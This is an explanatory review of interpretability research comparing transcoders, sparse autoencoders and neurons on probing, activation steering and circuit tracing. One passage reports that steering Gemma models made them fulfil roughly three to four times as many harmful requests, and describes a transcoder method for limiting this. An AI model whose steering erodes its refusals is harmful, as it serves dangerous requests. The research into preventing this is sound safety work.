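A latent that is active on 70% of positive texts and no negative texts has an AUC of 0.85. A neuron with a graded value on every text can have a similar AUC but misclassify more texts. If its values are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and average 1.5 standard deviations higher on positive texts, its AUC is about 0.86. On a balanced set of texts, the neuron's best cutoff misclassifies 23%, compared with 15% for the latent. How much this matters depends on whether the researchers thresholded the neurons before probing. They say in their summary that they did, but in their results they describe the neurons as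 dense, meaning without a threshold.

### Detecting 1,500 word pairs

The transcoders' few wins on the 113 tasks were consistently in detecting a particular pair of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test from 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". They drew the pairs from a billion tokens of web text and chose those whose words occur together much more often than chance would predict. Each pair had 1,600 positive examples and 1,600 negative ones. Half of the negatives contained the first word without the second, and half contained the second without the first. Shabalin and Piotrowski probed the first six layers and this time used validation data to choose the layer.

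On Gemma 3 4B, probes using one unit scored clearly higher on the transcoder than on the neurons, with average AUCs of 0.964 to 0.988 depending on the layer, against 0.854 to 0.891 for the neurons. With eight units, the neurons reached 0.982 to 0.991 and nearly matched the transcoder. The main text reports the neurons' average AUC as 0.988, which fits the scores with eight units but not those with one.

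The researchers checked whether the neurons represent these word pairs, as an AUC near 0.99 would normally suggest. For each pair, they took the unit selected by the best one-unit probe and looked up the web text on which it was most active. That text contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for the transcoder and in practically none for the neurons.

Both results can be true because AUC depends only on the texts in the test. A neuron could have an activation of 2 on "social security", 1 on texts with only one of the two words, and 9 on recipes. Its AUC would be 1 because it ranks every positive example above every negative one, and the test would miss its stronger response to recipes because it contains none. Like fuzzing and detection, the test also uses equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would give for word pairs as rare as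 three in a million tokens.

A unit can also get a high AUC by detecting some other difference between the two groups of texts. One latent that Kantamneni and colleagues examined reached an AUC of 0.82 at telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing, but it was active mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, the machine-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. A high AUC is therefore good evidence that a unit carries information that separates the test texts, but finding out whether it represents the concept in the task's name requires looking at what activates it elsewhere.

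Shabalin and Piotrowski's check is strict because it uses only a latent's strongest example. A latent could respond reliably to "social security" and still fail because it is most active on a related phrase. But the check does distinguish some dictionaries that have similar AUCs. On Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained with nested dictionaries, like the Matryoshka SAEs, passed for 21.7% of pairs, while an ordinary TopK transcoder with about the same AUC passed for 2.6%. The model's neurons passed for 0.6%.

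Transcoders can therefore have latents for rare and specific phrases that no single neuron represents, at least in early layers, where few transcoder latents are near copies of neurons. How often they do depends heavily on training, as the gap between 75.6% and 2.6% shows. The result favours transcoders over neurons, but the test did not include an SAE. A residual-stream SAE at the same layers might also have latents for common word pairs, because both words are still easy to read from the stream there.

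## Steering a model's output with transcoder and autoencoder latents

Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. It depends mainly on a dictionary's decoder, which determines what a latent writes. Sparse probes use only the encoder, which determines when a latent is active. Because interpretability scores and probing results depend little on the decoder, a dictionary that does well on both may still steer badly.

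### Where a latent reads and where it writes

A residual-stream SAE reads its latents from the same vector that it writes to. Let x be that vector, z_f the activation of latent f and d_f its decoder direction. The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of the direction:

x′ = x + α · m · d_f

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with a scale m, such as the latent's largest activation, so that α = 1 adds as much as the latent contributes at its peak. Without such a scale, the same multiplier can change activations slightly in one model and greatly in another. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a study of how models choose rhymes, built steering directions from differences between average activations. The direction had a length of 4.0 in a Llama model with about a billion parameters and 116.1 in a Gemma model with about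 two billion, so a shared multiplier would move Gemma's activations 29 times as far.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use clamping instead, which sets the latent to a fixed value c on every token. They decode the altered latents and then add back the SAE's reconstruction error, x − x̂. The other latents cancel out, which leaves

x′ = x + (c − z_f) d_f

Clamping a latent to 10 adds 7 units of its decoder direction on a token where its activation was 3, and 10 units on a token where it was inactive. Clamping it to 0 subtracts 3 units on the first token and changes nothing on the second. Without the error term, the model would run on the SAE's reconstruction, and its predictions would get worse even without steering.

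For a transcoder, the same steps give

y′ = MLP(x) + (c − z_f) d_f

A transcoder's encoder computes z_f from the layer's input, while d_f contributes to the layer's output. The block adds that output to the residual stream, so steering with a transcoder latent also adds a vector to the stream, just after the layer. The encoder direction detects a concept and the decoder direction causes an effect, and training doesn't require them to point the same way.

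An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input, so each latent has to write back roughly what it detects. A transcoder is trained to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, so its latents may write something different from what they detect. For instance, a transcoder latent that activates on city names might write whatever helps the model predict the country. Its label comes from the texts that activate it, so the label could be a poor guide to what happens when a researcher increases the latent's activation.

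Turning a latent down is harder with a skip transcoder, because setting latent f to zero doesn't remove what the linear path writes along d_f, as in the background section's worked example. Adding back the error term doesn't help, because the output is then MLP(x) − z_f d_f, and z_f is smaller than in a plain transcoder if the skip path supplies part of the contribution along d_f. A negative clamp can cancel the remainder, but the right value varies from token to token. Turning a latent up works the same way with or without a skip path.

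Switching off latents does not remove the information they fail to reconstruct. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off transcoder latents to change a model's answers in tasks such as translating a word. On some prompts, they could remove essentially all of the strongest latents without changing the output, and they found groups of latents with a causal effect for only seven words. They attribute this at least partly to the error term, the part the transcoder fails to reconstruct, which still carried relevant information.

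### AxBench and the low scores of SAEs

No published study appears to have compared MLP transcoders with SAEs on a general steering benchmark. Paulo and colleagues recommended switching to transcoders but did not test steering. The SAE results are therefore the baseline that transcoders would have to beat, and they were weak on the best-known benchmark.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on the instruction-tuned 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models, at two layers of each. It used 500 concepts per layer, sampled from the labels of Gemma Scope's SAEs. Each method had to make the model bring a concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model then gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score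 zero.

Two examples from Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same scoring, show how the ratings combine. With a latent for alcohol turned up, the model correctly explained how to say "good evening" in French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The answer scored 1 for fluency and 2 for both concept and instruction, which gives a total of 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer scored 2 for concept but 0 for instruction, which made the total 0.

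Telling the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning. Among methods that alter activations, only ReFT-r1 came close to these two. For ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues trained a single direction per concept on a small set of labelled examples. SAEs did worse than both ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. For detecting concepts, difference-in-means was among the best methods, and SAEs again did worse than both it and ReFT-r1.

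The other methods had an advantage because Wu and colleagues gave them up to 144 examples per concept, while the SAE had only a label. But the concepts came from the SAEs' own labels, so each one had a matching latent. SAEs could still fail on these concepts if the labels mostly described what activates a latent rather than what it does.

### Better labels for SAE latents

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by replacing the labels. They ran posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and used the users' tags for those posts, such as "baseball", as candidate labels. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activated the latent predicted the tag, using a version of F1 that can weight false positives more heavily.

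Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts carry a tag. Latent A picks out 60 of them and 5 untagged posts, while latent B picks out 90 and 50 untagged posts. B has a slightly higher ordinary F1, at 0.75 against 0.73. Jørgensen and Hansen's weighting counts each false alarm about ten times for a tag this common, which gives A 0.57 and B 0.26. The weighting may not be essential, as the ordinary F1 also seemed to work once they dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts.

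They then removed latents that had little direct effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. For each pair, they tried 20 clamping values on 20 instructions and chose among them by cross-validation. They say AxBench used a single strength for all latents. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength on half of each concept's ten instructions, which sounds more like a separate choice for each concept, so the change from AxBench may be smaller than it seems.

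With the new labels, SAE latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes little compute, had done in AxBench, but prompting still did better. In the paper's full title, Jørgensen and Hansen claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but in the text they claim only that SAEs come close to LoRA. Even that claim is loose, because they took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of rerunning it on their own concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because plain tags are easier for the model to interpret, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason.

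AxBench also sets a harder task. It starts from a concept and measures how well a method can steer towards it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start from the whole dictionary and measure how well its best-matched latents steer. When they tested 100 random latents with the published labels, the SAEs scored about as low as in AxBench. Latents chosen by the new procedure did better than random ones even with the old labels, so part of the gain comes from choosing latents and part from relabelling them. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a different set of SAEs, Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer well at all.

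Leaving out the check on a latent's effect on the output made little difference, so in these SAEs a latent that reliably detected a topic usually also steered towards it. The procedure could run unchanged on a transcoder because it needs only the encoder's activations. However, what a latent detects and what it writes may differ more in a transcoder, and it is unknown whether detection would still predict steering.

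### Does interpretability predict steering?

Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents also steer better. They trained 90 residual-stream SAEs, using five designs at six sparsity levels on a middle layer of each of Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. They measured interpretability with the automated test from *SAEBench* and steering with AxBench's procedure on 100 latents per SAE. For each of the 4,005 pairs of SAEs, they checked whether the SAE with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score.

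Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This correlation is the share of SAE pairs ranked in the same order by both scores minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The sparsest SAEs had the strongest relation, as the figures for the 15 SAEs at each level suggest:

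| Average active latents (L0) | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Only the first value is clearly different from zero. Paulo and colleagues' dictionaries had an L0 of 32 to 128, so their transcoders' lead in interpretability falls in the range where better interpretability seems to go with better steering. The lead is still weak evidence that transcoders steer better, because every SAE in the correlation had the same kind of target, and nobody has checked whether the correlation holds between dictionaries with different targets. The lead may also come largely from the input to the transcoders' encoders, and an encoder that is easier to describe doesn't make the decoder direction more useful for steering.

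Choosing the right latents mattered far more. Wang and colleagues turned up one latent at a time and measured how much this changed the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens. They ranked latents by the size of this change, divided them into tiers and kept the tier that steered best for each SAE.

| Model | All sampled latents | Selected by an earlier output-based score | Selected by change in token confidence |
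|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The scores run from 0 to 2, so even the selected latents steer poorly in absolute terms. Keeping the best tier for each SAE probably makes the new method look slightly better than it is. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.5% over the earlier score, but the averages in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%.

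They also conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears once they have selected good latents. Their evidence is a correlation of −0.07 between interpretability and the percentage gain in steering score from selection, not the score after selection. Suppose selection raises the steering score of a more interpretable SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and that of a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.20. Both gain 100%, so the gain is unrelated to interpretability, but the more interpretable SAE still scores twice as high. Their result shows only that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection.

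### Sparse-to-sparse learning

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a steering test on sentiment and truthfulness. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) proposed a new kind of dictionary and compared it with several SAEs, a transcoder and a cross-layer transcoder on eight models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B.

Their method trains one dictionary per layer. Each reads the residual stream entering a block and predicts the stream leaving it, so it covers both attention and the MLP. In the first phase, with 64 active latents, every dictionary except the last learns to predict the next state of the stream, and the last learns to match the model's next-token probabilities. In the second phase, with 32 active latents, training starts at the last layer and moves backwards. Each dictionary's prediction passes through the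 next layer's frozen encoder. The loss compares the resulting latent activations with those that the real stream produces, so each latent learns to write something that the next layer's encoder can detect.

To steer, Kaneko and colleagues subtract each latent's average activation on negative sentences from its average on positive ones, then add a multiple of these differences to the latents at every layer while the model generates text. For truthfulness, they use correct and incorrect answers instead of positive and negative sentences. They choose the multiple for each method so that steering always shifts the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of 0.05 nats per token. This prevents a method from scoring better just because its steering is stronger.

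The sentiment score is the change in the probability that a classifier calls the continuation positive, averaged over steering in both directions. The truthfulness score is the increase in the share of multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly.

| Dictionary | GPT-2 Large, sentiment | GPT-2 Large, truthfulness | Pythia-160M, sentiment | Pythia-160M, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
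| SAE | 0.146 | 0.293 | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| TopK SAE | 0.162 | 0.352 | 0.129 | 0.233 |
| SAE trained on the model's output | 0.174 | 0.432 | 0.158 | 0.283 |
| Transcoder | 0.155 | 0.332 | 0.122 | 0.214 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.170 | 0.391 | 0.137 | 0.253 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.197 | 0.498 | 0.152 | 0.308 |

The transcoder beat the basic SAE in all 16 combinations of model and task, and the cross-layer transcoder beat both. But on Pythia-160M and the three GPT-2 models, the TopK SAE beat the transcoder on both tasks. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output distribution beat the transcoder and the cross-layer transcoder in all 16 combinations. The sparse-to-sparse dictionaries performed best in 15. Steering performance seems to depend more on whether training accounts for a latent's later effects than on whether the dictionary reconstructs a state or predicts the next one.

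The transcoder's average lead over the basic SAE is also small, at 0.009 for sentiment and 0.036 for truthfulness. The truthfulness lead is about six of the 163 test questions. This transcoder appears to differ from the one in the other comparisons, because it predicts the whole residual stream after a block instead of the output of a single MLP layer.

Kaneko and colleagues measure each gain relative to the model with that method's dictionaries already inserted at every layer, so the gains leave out any harm from inserting them. On GPT-2 Large, inserting the transcoders raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 11.8% before any steering, compared with 6.8% for the sparse-to-sparse dictionaries. The truthfulness gains are surprisingly large for such a small shift in the output. On Gemma 2 2B, the new method's gain of 0.55 means about 90 more correct answers out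 of 163, and it would be good for another group to reproduce it. The study has no prompting or finetuning baseline, so we can't tell whether any of these dictionaries would do better than SAEs did on AxBench.

The rule for choosing latents can also determine the result of a comparison between kinds of transcoder. *Planning or Improvisation?* steered rhymes with the top five latents from an automatic ranking. With a single-layer transcoder on a Llama model, this raised the probability of the intended outcome by 0.986. On Gemma, the same rule failed for both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders, although hand-picked latents redirected the model with a probability of 0.457. The automatic rule alone would have suggested that neither kind can steer Gemma.

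### Training a transcoder to limit side effects

Steering can also unintentionally weaken other behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, try to prevent this with Supervised Transcoder Replacement, which trains a transcoder to replace one MLP layer and to cope with steering. The transcoder's formula has no skip path, so its output, apart from a constant, comes entirely from its latents.

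The method starts by selecting the 256 latents whose activations differ most between examples of the desired behaviour and its opposite. During training, it adds a learned steering vector to these latents and updates the transcoder and the vector together. The loss has three terms. Two apply with steering on, where one rewards the desired behaviour and the other penalises any change in the model's responses to harmful requests. The third applies with steering off and keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's. After training, the method discards the vector, freezes the transcoder and fits an existing steering method to the same 256 latents.

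Yu and colleagues measured the desired behaviour, a preference for accepting correction, as the probability that the model gives to whichever of two answers shows that preference. For the side effect, another language model judged how many of 1,073 harmful requests, drawn from three collections not used in training, the steered model fulfilled. The table gives results for a steering vector trained only to increase the desired behaviour. The first figure in each cell is the preference score (higher is better) and the second is the share of harmful requests fulfilled (lower is better), both in percent.

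| Model | Original, unsteered | Original, steered | Replacement, unsteered | Replacement, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.11 / 11.44 | 79.74 / 42.46 | 78.50 / 10.85 | 79.57 / 14.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.71 / 17.16 | 74.10 / 20.37 | 79.25 / 16.29 | 84.73 / 15.36 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.15 / 10.92 | 82.02 / 34.97 | 78.19 / 11.09 | 84.13 / 12.91 |

On the two Gemma models, steering the original roughly tripled or quadrupled the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled, but with the replacement it stayed near its unsteered level. The replacement helped about as much with a simpler method based on differences between activations. For a third method, OPIUM, which has its own protection term, the replacement helped on the Gemma models but made no clear difference on Llama.

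On Gemma 3 12B, almost half of the total gain in the desired behaviour came from swapping in the replacement, which raised the preference score from 73.15 to 78.19 with steering off. Yu and colleagues tested only one steering strength. In the Gemma transcoders, a latent's activation cannot fall below zero, so any part of the steering vector that would lower an inactive latent has no effect, and the actual steering can be weaker than the nominal strength. Testing a range of strengths would show whether weaker steering of the original model gives a similar trade-off.

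Every baseline steers the original model, and none uses an SAE or an ordinary transcoder, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of sparse latents from the benefit of training a component on examples of the behaviour to protect. Training the original MLP layer with the same three losses would be the natural control. Yu and colleagues also don't report interpretability scores for the retrained latents, so it isn't clear whether a researcher could still interpret the 256 steered latents.

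## Tracing circuits and testing them by intervention

Dunefsky and colleagues developed transcoders mainly for tracing circuits, because the connection between two transcoder latents is the same on every input. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used this property to graph the latents behind a single output, then tested the graph by changing latents in the original model. They applied this procedure to their 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

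### From a prompt to a graph

The procedure starts with a cross-layer transcoder, which reconstructs the MLP output of layer j from the latents of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷⱼ = W₁→ⱼ a₁ + W₂→ⱼ a₂ + … + Wⱼ→ⱼ aⱼ

Here aᵢ holds the latent activations at layer i, and Wᵢ→ⱼ is the decoder matrix from layer i to layer j. A per-layer transcoder has only the last term. The largest cross-layer transcoders had 10 million latents for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku. The replacement model uses ŷⱼ in place of each MLP output.

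Errors build up as the replacement model runs, so its transcoders receive inputs unlike those they saw in training. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trace circuits in the local replacement model, a version that they correct separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs, and the numbers by which it scales the residual stream before each layer. In the local replacement model, they hold the attention patterns and scaling factors at the recorded values. They also add to each layer's output the part of the recorded MLP output that the transcoder missed, which they call the error.

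The latents' thresholds are now the only nonlinear step left, so the raw value of each latent is a plain sum of contributions from earlier in the model. The attribution graph shows these sums. Its nodes are the active latents at each token position, the embeddings of the input tokens, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from latent s to latent t is

edge = activation of s × (sum over all linear paths from s's decoder to t's encoder)

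One path is the residual stream, and the others run through attention heads, which multiply the signal by their recorded attention weights. With a cross-layer transcoder, the sum also includes every decoder that s writes through before t reads.

About a hundred latents are active on each token, so even a short prompt can give millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of one node on another along paths of any length is

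B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For instance, an output might receive 80% of its input from latent P and 20% from an error node, while P receives half of its input from a token embedding and half from another error node. The embedding's influence on the output is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the error nodes have influences of 0.2 and 0.4. The default pruning method keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then prunes the edges between them. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500.

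The table gives the result for one prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that does not come from errors, counting pruned nodes as errors.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then group latents with similar roles by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. The open library *circuit-tracer* computes the same kind of graph for any model that already has per-layer or cross-layer transcoders.

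### What the procedure guarantees

The local replacement model exactly matches all of the original model's activations and outputs on the prompt it was built for. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder is good. Even a transcoder that always output zero would match perfectly, because the error nodes would then contain the whole MLP output.

The errors stay fixed when a researcher intervenes, so the corrected transcoder's output may no longer match the layer's. For example, suppose the layer is y = 0.8x + 2·max(0, x − 1), from the worked example in the background section, and a poor transcoder has the single latent max(0, x) with decoder weight 1.5. At x = 2, the layer outputs 3.6 and the transcoder 3.0, so adding the error of 0.6 makes them match exactly. If x is then lowered to 1.5, the layer outputs 2.2, but the transcoder with its fixed error outputs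 2.25 + 0.6 = 2.85. The layer's output drops by 1.4 and the corrected transcoder's by only 0.75, which underestimates the effect by almost half.

Error nodes also have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

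Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out how the model computes them. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this gap made their graphs essentially useless. Per-layer transcoders have the same limitation, since they also replace only MLP layers.

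### Changing latents in the original model

Ameisen and colleagues test a graph by changing a group of latents and calculating how this alters the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers. They then run the original model with the altered outputs, keeping the attention patterns fixed but letting the later MLP layers respond.

They traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. In the graph, one set of latents works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the latents for a first number ending in 6, the latents for the sum's last digit weakened, but those for its size hardly changed. The model answered 98 instead of 95, getting only the last digit wrong. When they suppressed the latents for the 9, it answered 91. These results support the claim that the two calculations run separately.

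Suppose the graph shows latent A activating a later latent B, B activating C, and C raising the probability of a word. Suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, because with attention and the MLP layers between them held fixed, A's effect on B is a dot product of fixed vectors, and the graph contains the same dot product. The more informative result is whether C and the word's probability also change as predicted.

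The researchers also made choices that helped the tests succeed. They usually multiplied activations by −1 because setting them to zero often changed the output too little. One group in the acronym example needed a factor of −5. For each group in that example, they picked the range of layers that had the largest effect on the output. The case studies therefore show that the latents can push the model in the predicted direction, but not how strongly the model normally relies on them.

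A more systematic test covered 20 prompts. The researchers switched off each latent in every graph, one at a time, and measured how much the later latents changed. The Spearman correlation between the graph's influence scores and these changes was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the graphs were fairly good at predicting which effects would be larger, but this result doesn't measure how well they predicted the size of the effects.

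Ameisen and colleagues also perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compared the resulting changes in the residual stream. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal size with that cosine would have an error of 0.4, so most of the disagreement at this distance could be about direction. The disagreement grew with each further layer, and the local replacement model got the size of the effects wrong far more than their direction, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect the fixed scaling factors are the cause, because the original model rescales a perturbation before each layer and the local replacement model doesn't.

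Without error nodes, the largest replacement model for the 18-layer model matched the original's top prediction on only half of the test prompts. This figure probably understates agreement on ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, on many prompts the error nodes are needed to get the right answer.

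### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Cross-layer transcoders agreed with the 18-layer model more often than per-layer ones with the same total number of latents. They also gave shorter graphs, because a per-layer transcoder often needs a new latent at every layer to keep representing the same concept. On a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer graph had a path of seven latents that all represented Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with latents in the first layer. The average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph.

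Ameisen and colleagues also use a stricter measure than completeness, called the replacement score. It is the share of the influence on the output that traces all the way back to input tokens rather than to error nodes. In the small example with latent P, it is 0.4. On a prompt taken from patent text, the scores were as follows.

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
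| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two types account for almost the same share of each node's input, so the large gap in replacement score probably comes from differences in path length. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, a path of 2.3 steps keeps 0.80^2.3, or about 0.60. At 78% per step, a path of 3.7 steps keeps about 0.40. Both are close to the measured scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt.

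In perturbation experiments, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders predicted the direction of the effects about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error one layer after the perturbation, but their errors grew slightly faster in later layers. Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter graphs and trace more of the influence back to the input, but there is little evidence that they reproduce the original model's response to a perturbation much better.

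Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B in *CLT-Forge*, an open library for training cross-layer transcoders. Their transcoders left 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model, so the higher scores are probably partly due to the models and prompts. They also tried training directly for the replacement score, but the results were unstable.

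### Higher agreement on Qwen 3 and on images

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement with per-layer transcoders in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* They studied AI agents that store facts between conversations, using Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. The replacement version of the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) gave the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time.

The prompts probably explain most of the gap between 98.7% and 50%. Each of Mao and colleagues' prompts ends partway through an answer in a fixed format. In one of the three tasks, the model must continue with one of four commands for adding, updating, deleting or leaving a stored fact. If the original model strongly prefers one command, the transcoders can make sizeable errors without changing the top choice. Ameisen and colleagues removed such confident predictions from their test. The Qwen transcoders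 are also large for such a small model, with 163,840 latents in each of 28 layers, about 4.6 million in total. Mao and colleagues don't say in the main text whether the replacement model included error nodes. It probably didn't, because agreement would be 100% with all of them in place and attention fixed.

Despite high agreement, the researchers did not find a working circuit for every task. They switched off each circuit's ten most important latents and compared the effect on the answer's probability with that of switching off ten random active latents in the same layers. The table shows the difference for two tasks.

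| Qwen 3 model | Extracting a fact to store | Choosing a command |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 |
| 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 |
| 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 |
| 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 |

In the 0.6B model, the latents for extracting a fact mattered no more than random ones. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models learn to choose a command before they can reliably extract facts. In the 8B model, the difference for extracting a fact rose from 0.224 to 0.358 when the researchers switched off 100 latents instead of ten, so larger models seem to use more latents for this task.

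Amplifying the circuit latents had much less predictable effects than switching them off. In the 4B model, multiplying by five the latents for extracting facts and answering from them cut the share of facts recalled from 84% to 22%, but multiplying them by ten gave 87%. A graph can correctly identify which latents matter and still poorly predict what happens at activations far above normal.

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested replacing MLP layers with transcoders in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They trained cross-layer transcoders on two versions of CLIP's 12-layer image network, with 128 active latents per token in two of the three designs. Averaged over layers, the transcoders left between 5% and 15% of the variance unexplained, and the middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct. The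 researchers then replaced consecutive MLP layers, letting the errors build up, while CLIP classified images by comparing them with the category names.

Replacing only later layers kept accuracy close to the original and sometimes raised it, as did replacing all layers for only the class token, which CLIP uses to summarise the image. Replacing every layer for every token lowered accuracy more. Per-layer transcoders gave very similar results. On the image generator in *DifFRACT*, replacing 32 MLP layers likewise kept the broad result but lost detail.

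Accuracy is a looser standard than agreement with the original model. A replacement that classifies better than the original must answer differently on some images, so the gain shows that it copies the original imperfectly. Chatzoudis and colleagues also trained each transcoder on the kind of images it was tested on, which may help it drop variation that doesn't matter for the categories being tested.

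### Circuits from autoencoders

Researchers can also trace circuits without replacing any layer. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE latents as the nodes and estimated each latent's effect with gradients:

effect of a latent ≈ (slope of the answer's score with respect to the latent) × (change in its activation)

The slope is calculated through the real MLP layers, so it depends on the input, a drawback that transcoders avoid. However, the calculation uses the original model's own response and can capture effects on attention patterns, which Ameisen and colleagues' graphs omit. A large effect of one SAE latent on another still doesn't show what the MLP layer between them computed.

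Marks and colleagues reported that about 100 latents explained most of a small Pythia model's behaviour on their tasks, while about 1,500 neurons explained half of it. The neuron count may be too high, given what Arora and colleagues found about neurons measured at the layer's output.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the circuits Marks and colleagues actually interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when only the circuit works normally. If the full model scores 4 on a task and the model with everything switched off scores 0, a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21 scores about 0.84.

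Like transcoder graphs, SAE circuits have error nodes, which contain whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. According to the survey, removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupts the model, so SAE circuits also depend on activity that their features don't explain. The faithfulness scores of SAE circuits can't be compared with the replacement scores of transcoder graphs, because faithfulness describes performance on a whole task and the replacement score describes the graph for one prompt.

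### How a skip path changes the edges

Paulo and colleagues ran no circuit experiments, but they expected skip transcoders to be better for circuits because they reconstruct the layer more accurately. They also thought the skip path was unlikely to interfere with gradient-based circuit discovery. The algebra supports this for the calculation itself, though the skip path makes the circuit's edges harder to interpret.

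Take a latent i in layer 1 and a latent j in layer 4, and leave out attention. With plain per-layer transcoders, the direct contribution is zᵢ × (eⱼ · dᵢ), the formula that Dunefsky and colleagues used. With skip transcoders, layer 2 reads a stream that contains zᵢdᵢ, and its skip matrix W₂ adds zᵢW₂dᵢ to the stream. After layer 2, the stream therefore contains zᵢ(I + W₂)dᵢ, where I is the identity matrix. Layer 3 does the same to this new vector, so that

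contribution of i to j = zᵢ × eⱼ · (I + W₃)(I + W₂) dᵢ

Everything after zᵢ is still a fixed number that a researcher can compute from the weights, provided that the scaling factors are fixed as before. But the product contains four paths:

(I + W₃)(I + W₂) = I + W₂ + W₃ + W₃W₂

For example, let dᵢ = (1, 0) and eⱼ = (0, 1). Let W₂ add half of the first coordinate to the second, and let W₃ add 0.4 times the second coordinate to itself.

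| Path from layer 1 to layer 4 | Contribution per unit of zᵢ |
|---|---|
| straight through the residual stream | 0 |
| through W₂ only | 0.5 |
| through W₃ only | 0 |
| through W₂, then W₃ | 0.2 |
| total | 0.7 |

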